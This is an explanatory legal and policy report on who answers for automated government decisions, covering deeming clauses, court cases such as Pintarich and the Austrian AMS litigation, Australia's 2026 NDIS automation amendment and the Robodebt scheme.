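# State responsibility for automated government decisions and the powers needed to oversee them

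## What is an automated government decision, and what does it mean to answer for it?

An automated government decision is one that affects a person and that a computer system issues, or effectively determines, without an official judging the individual case. Agencies make such decisions about welfare benefits, taxes, visas and debts. The system need not use artificial intelligence; it can be a program that calculates a pension from a formula in a statute. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a report by Australia's information regulator, counts everything from simple calculators to machine learning as automated decision-making. Decision support is a related practice in which a system scores, sorts or drafts, but an official formally decides.

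Administrative law, which controls how public agencies use their powers, developed on the assumption that a person or group of people made each decision. Ng (2025) points out in *Technology and Public Law* that, under this assumption, there was also someone responsible for the decision. When no official handles the individual case, it is much less clear who has to explain a mistake or pay for it.

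### Why governments automate

Much of the pressure to automate comes from the volume of cases. Ng reports that American social security claimants waited more than 605 days on average for a hearing in 2017, and that 10,000 died waiting that year. Human adjudicators are also inconsistent. Ng cites some who granted 3 percent of the claims before them and others who granted 88 percent, and immigration researchers call the same problem in their field "refugee roulette". Hoegberg, in *Automated Decision Making in Public Policy*, also links the spread of automation to staff shortages and tight public budgets.

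Some scholars go further and argue that automation suits the aims of administrative law. Much of that law exists to keep officials within the powers a legislature gave them, and a program has no private interests and takes no bribes. Someone must also state the program's objective precisely before it can run, which pushes agencies towards clearer rules. On this view, courts need not understand every calculation, since they already accept readings from instruments that an agency has shown to be accurate. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, likewise sees a gain for the rule of law when a system applies the same rule to everyone and leaves no room for whim. But he warns that a simple algorithm handles unusual cases badly, and that a government may strip the nuance out of a policy to make it programmable.

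The argument also depends on the program encoding the law correctly. If a programmer misreads the statute, the system will apply the misreading to every case.

### Where support ends and decision begins

Government systems range from those that support an official's decision to those that make it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, lists systems that make a decision, recommend one, prompt an official with the relevant law, write summaries or preliminary assessments, or gather facts by matching data from elsewhere. Only the first kind appears to automate the decision, but a preliminary assessment settles the outcome just as firmly if nobody questions it.

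Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the federal rules cover any system that makes or assists an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision. They exclude plain calculations and criteria that a law states outright, such as a minimum age of 18, because these require no judgement. The directive therefore covers a score that an officer merely consults, but not a fully automatic refusal on grounds of age.

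Lawyers call a decision discretionary if it requires such judgement rather than just applying a fixed rule to known facts. Statutes typically indicate discretion with phrases like "the Secretary may", or with tests such as whether an applicant is a "fit and proper person". The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that agencies get legal advice on whether they may automate discretionary decisions.

Austria spent five years arguing about what counts as an automated decision. Its public employment service, the AMS, had built a system that estimated each jobseeker's prospects from details such as age, gender, education, health and work history, and sorted people into high, medium and low groups. The aim was to focus counsellors' effort on the middle group, where help was expected to make the most difference. In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the system's use.

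*Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) describes the litigation, which concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020 because counsellors had the final say. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling, relying on a judgment the EU's Court of Justice had given two weeks earlier about SCHUFA, a credit-scoring agency. Under that judgment, a score can itself be the automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it strongly. Instructions telling counsellors not to accept the result unquestioningly were not enough, on their own, to stop it from being an automated decision.

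The case went back to the lower court, which found for the AMS again on 1 September 2025, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025). PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the court found counsellors were trained to assess prospects independently, had express authority to correct the system's values, and always interviewed the jobseeker first. By then, the project was over and the AMS had already had to delete the data, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

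The same software can therefore support human decisions in one office and produce automated decisions in another, depending on what staff do with its output. An official's signature does not prove that a person made the decision. Training and a formal right to disagree are better evidence of human control, but they do not show how often counsellors would have departed from the score.

### Four kinds of system

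How much control officials keep also depends on the technology. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. Glass-box and black-box systems both make predictions from past data, but an expert can read what the program has learned only in a glass-box system. Combining these two classes leaves four kinds.

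In a fixed-rule system, people write every step in advance. Florida, Texas and California have benefit eligibility platforms that work this way. Control passes from the caseworker to whoever writes the code, but people can still read the code, and a programmer who finds a faulty line can fix it for everyone. Finding it may be hard, because thousands of rules can interact in ways too complex for anyone to keep track of. A readable rule can also be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine one that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, and so denies them to women on maternity leave.

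Statistical prediction replaces the written rule with patterns that a program extracts from old cases. Officials still choose the data and decide what score should trigger action. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a statistical formula whose weights auditors can inspect. Auditors cannot inspect more complex models this way, so they have to test them by varying the inputs and watching the results. In a workplace case, Amazon had no single rule it could delete to stop its résumé-screening tool from marking down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports, and it scrapped the tool.

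Systems that generate text, such as the large language models behind chatbots, usually come from an outside company that trained them for general purposes. The agency can write instructions and supply documents, but has little control over the model. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. An agency cannot regain control by asking the system for its reasons, because the explanation may read well but have little to do with how the system reached the output. The system may also produce different content from the same input, as one expert told the Senate inquiry behind the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, so repeating a case may not reproduce the mistake.

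Agents carry out many steps in a row, such as querying databases or operating other software, without an official approving each one. Estonia is rebuilding Bürokratt, a government chatbot that began with hand-coded rules, so that it can fetch information from across the public sector. Checking only an agent's final answer is not enough, because the agent may have taken a step that no official would have allowed. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore call for runtime oversight, the ability to monitor and constrain an agent and to intervene while it is working. They add that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents handle administrative tasks.

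### An invented agency

Suppose a benefits agency's system issues 200,000 decisions a month, and 2 percent of them are wrong. Each month, 4,000 people receive a refusal, a debt or a payment that the law does not support.

The caseworkers whom the system replaced may have been no more accurate than its 98 percent, but their mistakes would have been scattered. A single faulty rule misjudges every person whose circumstances match it, not just the people whose files are on one tired caseworker's desk. Deakin Law School similarly told the Parliament of Australia that violations that would ordinarily affect a small group become systemic when an algorithm applies to everyone in a similar position.

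The figures are round numbers for easy arithmetic, and real systems have done far worse. Michigan's MiDAS, which looked for unemployment fraud, treated any discrepancy in a person's data as evidence of illegal conduct. Ng gives its error rate as 93 percent and says it falsely accused more than 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015.

### Four ways of answering

A state can answer for errors in automated decisions legally, financially or politically, or through officials who are held personally responsible. All four depend on attribution, the legal step that makes an act count as the state's.

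Answering legally for a decision means that a court can set it aside, but only on limited grounds. English judges ask whether the procedure was proper, whether the decision-maker had the power to decide, and whether the result fell within the range of reasonable responses. They do not generally ask whether the decision was the best one, as Sales explains. A claimant who wins may only get a second decision, which is not enough for someone who has already lost a home because of the first.

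Answering for a decision financially means repaying what the state wrongly took and compensating people for the damage. In Michigan the two came years apart. The unemployment agency agreed in a 2017 settlement to refund money collected under certain fraud determinations, but the state's supreme court did not rule until 2022 that people could sue state agencies for damages over violations of their constitutional rights. A $20 million settlement followed in January 2023. Divided among all 40,000 people the system had falsely accused, it would come to at most $500 each. Ng reports that 1,100 of them had filed for bankruptcy.

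Ministers answer politically when they explain themselves, lose office or change the law. Parliamentary committees and ombudsmen can force a response, and after a large enough scandal a government may set up a public inquiry, as Australia did over the unlawful welfare debts of its Robodebt scheme. None of this by itself repays or compensates a claimant.

Personal accountability, where an official faces discipline or prosecution, is the hardest kind to achieve. A minister orders savings, managers authorise a system, technical staff buy or build it, and frontline staff use it. Ng finds that after the large scandals it is hard to pinpoint who was responsible. The opposite danger is that blame falls on the person working most closely with the system, who may have had very little control over it. Rystrøm and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this.

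Responsibility is harder to assign when an outside company supplies the system. Witnesses before the Parliament of Australia disagreed about whether liability for automated systems should rest with the developer, the organisation using the system, or whichever party failed to prevent the harm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman takes a firmer position on public agencies, saying that hiring an outside company to build a system does not relieve an agency of its own obligations.

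### Three powers of oversight

A state answers for a decision after the harm has occurred. Limiting the harm while a system is still running requires three separate powers: to know what the system is doing, to correct an individual case, and to stop the system.

The power to know matters because the people affected see only their own cases. Each of the 4,000 people in the invented agency example has one letter and may not realise that a computer produced it. Only someone who can examine many cases together will notice that they all result from the same rule. Reporting duties are one way to supply that knowledge. They require an agency to tell the affected person, a regulator, parliament or the public how its system works and how it fails.

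An official with the power to correct can replace the system's result in a single case, which is called an override. This may be all the claimant needs, but the other 3,999 wrong decisions from that month remain in place, along with the rule that produced them, unless someone reports the fault and has it repaired.

A shutdown power is legal authority to suspend or end the operation of a whole system. Austria's data protection authority used one against the AMS. In Michigan, the halt to unreviewed automation that Ng describes came from a lawsuit, two years after the period of false accusations ended. Proposals for new regulators do not always include this power. Australia's Robodebt inquiry recommended a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions. The campaign group Digital Rights Watch asked the Parliament of Australia for a regulator that could also prohibit the use of unsafe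 systems.

If the invented agency switches off its system, it stops making 4,000 wrong decisions a month, but it also stops making 196,000 right ones, many of which provide payments that people live on. Whoever has the power to suspend the system therefore needs a fallback procedure that can handle 200,000 cases a month while the system is off.

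## Whose decision is it when a computer decides?

A court reviewing a government decision needs to know who made it and whether that person had the legal power to do so. Statutes give such powers to office-holders, such as ministers, department heads and agency chief executives, who can usually delegate them to staff. A court can set aside a decision made by someone without the power, however sensible it was, but it may have nothing to set aside if no person made a decision.

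A computer program holds no office, so legislatures and courts have had to decide who legally makes the decisions it produces. Australia usually attributes a program's decisions to an official. Germany and France restrict what a program may decide alone. Spain requires agencies to name a body that will answer any challenge, and Austrian courts look for an official who had enough influence over the result.

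### Deeming clauses in Australian law

A deeming clause is a statutory rule that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named minister or official. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 is typical. It allows the Secretary, who heads the department, to use computer programs "for any purposes for which the Secretary may make decisions". The programs must be "under the Secretary's control", and a decision that one of them makes "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

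*Digital Governance and Neoliberalism* (Jobberns and Guihot, 2024) found 35 Commonwealth Acts that let computers make decisions, on subjects including social security, migration, citizenship, patents, health and customs. Most follow this two-part pattern. Governments often put the clauses into omnibus bills, which amend many laws at once, and most passed with little or no debate. Section 6A was introduced in a 2001 bill about recovering debts. In the explanatory memorandum, the government said automatic deductions from people's payments would always be a cost-effective way to collect debts.

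A deeming clause lets a court hold an official to the statute. The Secretary cannot disown an unlawful decision by pointing out that only the program handled the case, and any statutory duty to give reasons also falls on the Secretary. But the Secretary need not have read the file or know how the program works. In child support, a department's Secretary arranges for the program, but an official called the Registrar controls it, and its decisions count as the Registrar's. The person legally responsible for a child support decision may therefore not be the person who chose the system.

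The clauses are also very broad, and Jobberns and Guihot read them as covering discretionary decisions as well as those that apply a fixed rule. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, a now-defunct federal advisory body, recommended that computers make final decisions only where no discretion was involved. Parliament did not include that limit in the clauses it passed afterwards, and the one in the National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 has the same terms as earlier ones.

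### The Pintarich letter

Where no deeming clause applies, an Australian court may find that a computer-generated letter is not a decision. The Federal Court did so on appeal in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

In December 2014 the tax office wrote to Mr Pintarich, agreeing to accept a lump sum of about $839,000 by the end of January 2015. The letter described this figure as including an estimate of the interest on his tax debt. He paid it, but the tax office later told him he still owed interest. An officer had entered details into a computer system that produced the letter from a template, and had not read the letter before it went out.

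Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a decision to waive the remaining interest, which would have bound the tax office. Two of the three judges disagreed. Following an earlier case, they held that a decision requires both "reaching a conclusion on a matter as a result of a mental process" and an outward act that expresses the conclusion. The officer had never made up his mind to waive the interest, so the letter did not contain a decision, even though it appeared to grant the waiver.

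Justice Kerr dissented, writing that the "legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static" because automated systems were already producing complex decisions without human thought about the case. He also thought fairness required that people be able to rely on what looks like a decision from an agency, and that the agency not be free to say later that no decision had been made.

The ruling's reach is unclear. The computer in *Pintarich* filled in a template on an officer's instructions rather than weighing an application and reaching a result. But the majority's reasoning seems to apply with even more force to a system that handles a case from start to finish, because no official considers the case at all. In *Pintarich*, requiring a mental process helped the agency, and the taxpayer lost the benefit of a letter he had acted on.

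Deeming clauses only partly solve this problem. Section 6A(2) treats "a decision made by the operation of a computer program" as the Secretary's decision, which assumes that a program can make one. This wording is less helpful where a statute requires an official to be "satisfied" of something before acting, because it does not explain how a program could be satisfied.

### Germany and France limit what a program may decide

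German law avoids the difficulty by allowing full automation only where the decision requires no judgement. Since 2017, section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automatic administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and there is, in translation, "neither discretion nor a margin of assessment".

German lawyers distinguish two kinds of latitude. Discretion concerns what an authority does once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to impose a fine or give a warning. A margin of assessment concerns whether those conditions are met, where the statute uses a term that calls for expert or personal evaluation, such as a candidate's suitability for a post. Section 35a rules out full automation if the law gives the authority either kind.

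When an authority uses automation, the act also requires it to consider relevant facts from the person concerned that the automatic procedure would not pick up. A claimant can therefore insist that the authority take unusual circumstances into account.

However, the general act does not govern tax and social benefits, the two fields where agencies automate most and make the most decisions. These fields have their own procedural codes, which allow full automation unless something about the case gives an official reason to handle it. The codes do not repeat the ban on discretion, so German law is less strict in these fields than elsewhere.

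France's limit depends on the technology. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, upheld a data protection law that let agencies base individual decisions on an algorithm alone, but only because of several safeguards. The agency must tell the person that it used an algorithm and explain the main features on request. If the person appeals to the agency, it cannot decide the appeal by algorithm alone.

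The Council then added its own limit by barring agencies from basing a decision solely on algorithms that can revise the rules they apply "without the control and validation" of the body in charge of the processing. It did so because that body must be able to explain to the person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how the system handled their case. If the rules can change without anyone's approval, perhaps nobody will know which rule applied when the decision was made.

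The ban does not cover all machine learning. An agency can train a model on old cases, freeze it, test it and put it into use. Once frozen, the model will not revise anything by itself. But the agency would still have to explain in detail how the model treated a particular person, and that requirement may be harder to meet if the model is complex.

### Spain names the bodies responsible

Spanish law accepts that some administrative acts have no human author and requires agencies to assign responsibility for them in advance. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 defines an automated administrative action as one that a public body carries out entirely by electronic means in an administrative procedure, with no public employee directly involved.

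Before using such a system, the administration must designate the body or bodies competent to define its specifications and handle its programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control. Where appropriate, it must also designate who will audit the system and its source code. It must separately identify the body "that is to be considered responsible for the purposes of challenge".

This is more informative than an Australian deeming clause, which leaves out everyone who built or maintains the system. In the previous section's invented benefits agency, a Spanish-style designation would show which office wrote the faulty rule and which was supposed to catch it. A claimant would also know whom to sue. But the body that defends the decision may not be the one that wrote or checked the rule, and article 41 does not require it to understand the program.

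### The Austrian test of decisive influence

The Austrian test is closer to the question in *Pintarich*. According to epicenter.works, a digital rights group in Vienna, Austrian courts have long held that an automated decision counts as an act of the state only if a human official retains "decisive influence" over it. Without that influence, the decision has no legal force, even if it is printed on government letterhead.

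The decisive influence test determines whether the state has acted. The outcome of the AMS litigation depended on a separate question, whether a score was itself an automated decision under EU law.

The courts developed the decisive influence test decades ago, for programs that followed fixed rules. An official who specifies every rule can plausibly claim decisive influence over the result, even without seeing the individual file, because the program only applies those rules. This claim is much weaker for a language model, whose output nobody has specified in advance. According to epicenter.works, nobody has a workable answer for what decisive influence means when the system cannot fully explain its own output. The difficulty is real, though the group has reason to stress it because it is campaigning against a draft law that would allow fully automated decisions across most of the Austrian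 administration.

### Australia's 2026 disability amendment

Australia has now gone further than a deeming clause like section 6A. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disability, and had 774,456 participants on 31 March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The government introduced the bill in May 2026, mainly to slow the growth of the scheme's spending and reduce fraud. One part allows the chief executive (CEO) of the agency that runs the scheme to automate administrative actions, including those involving an "evaluative determination".

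The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), in which the government explains the bill clause by clause, defines this term as any of three things:

- "a discretion being exercised"
- "an evaluative judgement being made"
- "a state of mind being formed"

Another provision of the same scheme shows what these words mean in practice. From December 2026, providers and participants must claim payment within 90 days of a support being delivered. The CEO may accept a late claim if "satisfied that exceptional circumstances apply" and that the claim came within a reasonable period. Being satisfied is a state of mind, and deciding whether the circumstances are exceptional and the delay reasonable requires evaluative judgement. A program can check the 90-day limit, but it cannot determine whether a family crisis was exceptional unless someone has already specified which crises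 qualify.

Under the amendment, before a program makes an evaluative determination, the CEO must publish a "standard operating procedure instrument" that sets out how such a determination "should always be made". The CEO must also be satisfied that the relevant circumstances are "sufficiently objective in nature to be discerned by a computer program". In effect, the CEO exercises the judgement once, in writing, and the program applies the result to everyone.

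This would normally conflict with administrative law. Officials with discretion must consider each case on its merits and cannot bind themselves in advance to a rigid rule. The New South Wales Ombudsman warned in 2021 that if automation stops an administrator from exercising genuine discretion, the system is inconsistent with the statute and its outputs are unlawful. The amendment addresses this conflict by giving the agency express authority.

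The government's main reason for the change was that the agency deals with participants, families and providers thousands of times a day. It argued that the agency needs automation to provide "high quality, efficient and timely services". It expected programs to handle both whole actions and the parts of an action that lead up to a human decision.

To keep the CEO accountable, the government gave that office duties that nobody else can take on. The CEO must personally arrange each use of automation, in writing, and take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what a human could lawfully have done. If the CEO is satisfied that an automated action is not "correct or preferable", the CEO may substitute a different one. If the agency has to notify someone of an automated action, the notice must state that a program took it. The agency's annual report must include information about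 the actions the CEO replaced or found unsatisfactory.

### The objections

The most detailed criticism came from Edward Santow, Australia's Human Rights Commissioner from 2016 to 2021, and two colleagues at the Human Technology Institute in Sydney. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, told a Senate committee in May that, to their knowledge, no Australian law had ever explicitly authorised computers to make discretionary decisions. This is consistent with Jobberns and Guihot's reading of the older clauses, which are broad enough to include discretion but don't mention it.

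Brennan and colleagues did not object to all automation. They gave the example of a benefit for anyone listed as a citizen in a certain database, where a program can check eligibility at least as accurately as a person can. If the law instead reserves the benefit for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, somebody has to judge how likely poverty is for each person. A simple program makes that judgment by forcing people into fixed categories, and a more advanced one by relying on patterns from other people's cases. They recommended that the law generally forbid automated discretion except where the result clearly benefits the person. They noted that every example of automation in the government's original memorandum involved rejecting a claim.

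They were also worried about how far automation could spread. The bill listed provisions that the CEO could automate, but it also let the minister add any other provision of the NDIS Act by legislative instrument, a form of secondary law that either house of Parliament can veto. In theory, the minister could extend automation to the whole scheme this way. The standard operating procedures get even less scrutiny, because Parliament cannot veto them.

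Part of this dispute is about how the government intends to use the power. In a June article published by UTS (2026), Santow and Sacher quoted the government as describing the automation of "low-value, routine claims" that meet clearly defined criteria. They would have been less concerned about a bill limited to such claims, but its wording was much broader and could cover decisions about what support a person needs.

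Brennan and colleagues raised a different objection to the CEO's personal power to substitute a decision, which the government presented as accountability at the highest level. They pointed out that, because the CEO could not delegate the power, ordinary staff would be unable to correct a wrong result even when they could see the mistake. Every request would go to one office, in a scheme with more than three-quarters of a million participants. The bill did not oblige the CEO to consider a request, so people would depend on the CEO's discretion.

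The government and Santow also disagree about whether automated decisions can still be reviewed. In merits review, another official or a tribunal looks at the facts again and can replace the decision, whereas a court generally checks only whether the decision was lawful. Merits review matters a great deal in the NDIS, where Brennan and colleagues reported that the agency's decision changed in 73 percent of cases before the Administrative Review Tribunal in 2024–25. The government says that rights to merits review "remain unchanged", but iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* quotes Santow as warning that it "will be harder to review an automated NDIS decision".

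The argument depends on an existing section of the NDIS Act, under which the CEO cannot review the CEO's own decisions. This causes little trouble when a staff member decides a case under delegation, because a more senior colleague can conduct the internal review. But if only the CEO can replace a program's decision, there may be nobody to review it internally. Brennan and colleagues called this the "apparent effect" of the bill and asked for clarification. Two weeks later, Santow and Sacher wrote without qualification that the bill removed internal review for automated decisions.

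The more cautious version is better supported, because the bill also stated that the CEO's substitution power did not limit other rights of review. A tribunal or court may have to decide how the provisions fit together. Naming a very senior author still has an unexpected drawback, because the agency may have no one above that person to check the work.

### The clause as enacted

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) highlights one change Parliament made to the automation provisions. Under an amendment of 1 July, the CEO must publish details of certain automated arrangements on the agency's website at least seven days before they start.

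The Senate made further changes on 18 August, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists none on automation. The three-part definition and the CEO's role therefore appear to have become law as the revised memorandum describes them. Brennan and colleagues had asked for a ban on automated discretion and a power for staff to correct results, but the department's two summaries mention neither.

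The bill is now Act No. 66 of 2026, and the Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force. The automation provisions were due to start on the seventh day after royal assent.

### Can the named author explain the decision?

Suppose an agency automates the rule on late claims, and a woman's claim is rejected because she submitted it after 120 days. She had been caring for a dying parent. She wants to know why this did not count as an exceptional circumstance.

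Under a clause like section 6A, she can hold the Secretary responsible, but the Secretary has never seen her claim. Someone in the department would have to reconstruct what the program did. They could do so if people wrote the rules and kept a record of the version in use, but it may be impossible with some forms of machine learning. Jobberns and Guihot note that these often cannot provide the causal explanations that governments traditionally give as reasons. A private supplier may also refuse to reveal how its product works.

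If the statute gives the authority the final say on what "exceptional" means, German law would not let a program decide her case under section 35a, because the word leaves too much to judgement. When German agencies do automate a decision, the general procedure act lets the notice omit the responsible official's name and signature, although the authority is still its author in law. The notice can also omit the reasons if the circumstances do not call for them.

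Of the rules in this section, the French one comes closest to guaranteeing her an explanation, because it bars an agency from relying solely on an algorithm if the agency cannot explain how the algorithm treated her. Deeming clauses and article 41 only identify who must answer for the decision.

Under the NDIS amendment, she would learn from the notice that a program rejected her claim, and the published procedure should show what counts as exceptional. If caring for a dying parent is not listed, she has found the reason. But if it is listed and the program missed her evidence, the notice need not include that information. Brennan and colleagues wanted the law to require an explanation of the legal and factual basis of each decision that affects a person's rights, because people cannot challenge a calculation they cannot see. The CEO's written arrangements should identify the staff who would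 normally have made the decision, but those arrangements are internal documents.

Agencies can also avoid the problem of authorship by not calling the computer's output a decision. The NDIS is introducing a tool called I-CAN to assess what support people need. Under the government's plans, as Brennan and colleagues describe them, an assessor would interview the participant and enter the answers. The assessor could ask for another assessment with different inputs, but could not amend the funding plan the tool generates. The agency's spokesperson said I-CAN was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would carry out the assessments.

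The department's consultation papers describe the assessment as merely "an input into the decision to approve a plan", so participants could not appeal against it separately. The tribunal could send a person back for another assessment but could no longer rewrite the plan. An official would approve every plan and would clearly be the legal decision-maker. If a participant asked why the budget was too small, the official could point to the assessment, which neither of them would have the power to change.

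## What happened when automated decisions went wrong in Australia and the Netherlands?

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used automated income checks to reclaim welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax administration wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare subsidies, often treating them as fraudsters. Both governments eventually admitted they had been wrong and promised compensation. In each country, a government lawyer had identified serious legal problems years before the practice ended.

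### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight because the law required their income to be tested fortnight by fortnight. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first class-action settlement, describes how Robodebt checked those reports. The system took the pay that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights under review, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

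If the average was higher, the system automatically sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the figures. If the person did not explain the difference with evidence such as payslips or bank statements, the system treated the average as correct and demanded repayment. Some reviews went back to 2010–11, so people had to find payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

A simplified example shows how this creates a false debt. Suppose a shop keeps a casual worker on its books all year. She earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 busy fortnights and nothing for the other 13. She claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight only while she has no work. Under the benefit's income test, she can earn $100 a fortnight without penalty and then loses 50 cents for every further dollar. She reports her earnings correctly, and the agency pays her correctly. Robodebt would check her record as follows:

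- Annual pay: 13 × $2,000 = $26,000
- Averaged pay: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Benefit due on averaged pay: $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $150 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: 13 × ($600 − $150) = $5,850

She owes nothing, but unless she can produce old records the system will demand $5,850.

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight but fails for people with irregular work, who are common among benefit recipients. Students are particularly exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explained in The Conversation.

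In 2021 Australia's Federal Court declared debt decisions invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person's pay was constant. A decision could therefore be invalid even if the amount was right. The government had to establish that someone owed money before demanding it, and a person's failure to answer a letter did not establish that.

### The warnings about Robodebt

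The Department of Human Services ran the payments and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. According to LSJ, a journal for lawyers in New South Wales, Human Services set out the scheme's main features in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle. Social Services asked for its own legal advice, and in November its lawyers said that income averaging "did not accord with legislation".

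A cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the budget proposal before the committee mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reproduces these findings.

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, and later told the ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". Human Services paused the system in January 2017 to fix problems with how recipients experienced it, but kept using averaging.

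The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating consistently with the law. The system resumed after the Ombudsman's report. A senior Social Services official, Serena Wilson, had misled the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she left the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first response. She then falsely told the Ombudsman that Social Services no longer thought the scheme needed new legislation because the departments had changed how they planned to use averaging.

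By 30 May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace individual decisions, had also rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government neither stopped using averaging nor appealed to a court that could settle the question. Murphy found that doing either could have avoided a great deal of hardship.

Social Services received another warning in August 2018, from the law firm Clayton Utz, but did not pass the advice to Human Services. The Royal Commission found that if the advice had been shared, it should have led Human Services to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, earlier. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that the government had no proper legal basis for debts that rested solely on averaging. Human Services then took six weeks to share that advice with Social Services, according to Lawyers Weekly.

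About four-fifths of the reviews belonged to programs that started after journalists and recipients had exposed the problem. The Australian Government listed 220,439 reviews before 2017 and another 928,751 across the two programs that followed.

### What stopped Robodebt

One recipient, Deanna Amato, forced the government to concede by bringing a test case. On 27 November 2019 it consented to court orders declaring that her debt, which was based on income averaging, was invalid. That month it also announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

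By then, the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,000 each. It had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors.

### Who answered for Robodebt

After *Amato* the government cancelled the debts and promised to refund everything it had collected on them. It had repaid $707.9 million by the time it settled the class action. The first settlement added $112 million, including legal costs, for about 394,000 people. This was less than $300 each, mainly as compensation for the time the government had held their money. Around 202,000 other members of the class action received nothing because the government had calculated their debts from payslips and other records instead of averages.

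Justice Murphy called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration" when he approved that settlement in 2021. But he saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known it was unlawful, and he thought a mistake more likely than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme began the following year, after a change of government. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with social security law, and that its projected savings were unrealistic. QLS Proctor reported that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for government automation, in addition to its proposed audit body.

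The inquiry's evidence also led the claimants' lawyers, Gordon Legal, to appeal against the first settlement in September 2024. A year later, the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the new settlement's total at $548.5 million. The total also includes $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for running the settlement scheme, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

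The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The catchwords to the judgment by Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, include "ministerial incompetence" and "knowledge of or reckless indifference to such unlawfulness". These are headings for the issues in the case, not findings against any particular minister, but they show how much the litigation had changed since 2021. The scheme cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026).

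Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, almost nine years after *Amato*. Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices, and their mothers both took part in the class actions, as SBS reported.

Holding individuals accountable took almost as long. In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission: five public servants and Scott Morrison, social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister. The anti-corruption body announced in June 2024 that it would not investigate, saying the Royal Commission had already examined the conduct exhaustively.

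In October 2024, the official who oversees the anti-corruption body found that its head had declared a conflict of interest but had not sufficiently removed himself from that decision. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, an independent delegate reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that an investigation was in the public interest.

It published its findings on 11 March 2026, concluding that Wilson and Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had misled two Social Services officers in 2015 by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging. The investigators were not satisfied that he also meant to mislead the cabinet committee, because others might by then have persuaded him that the scheme needed no new legislation. They cleared Morrison and the other three officials of corrupt conduct.

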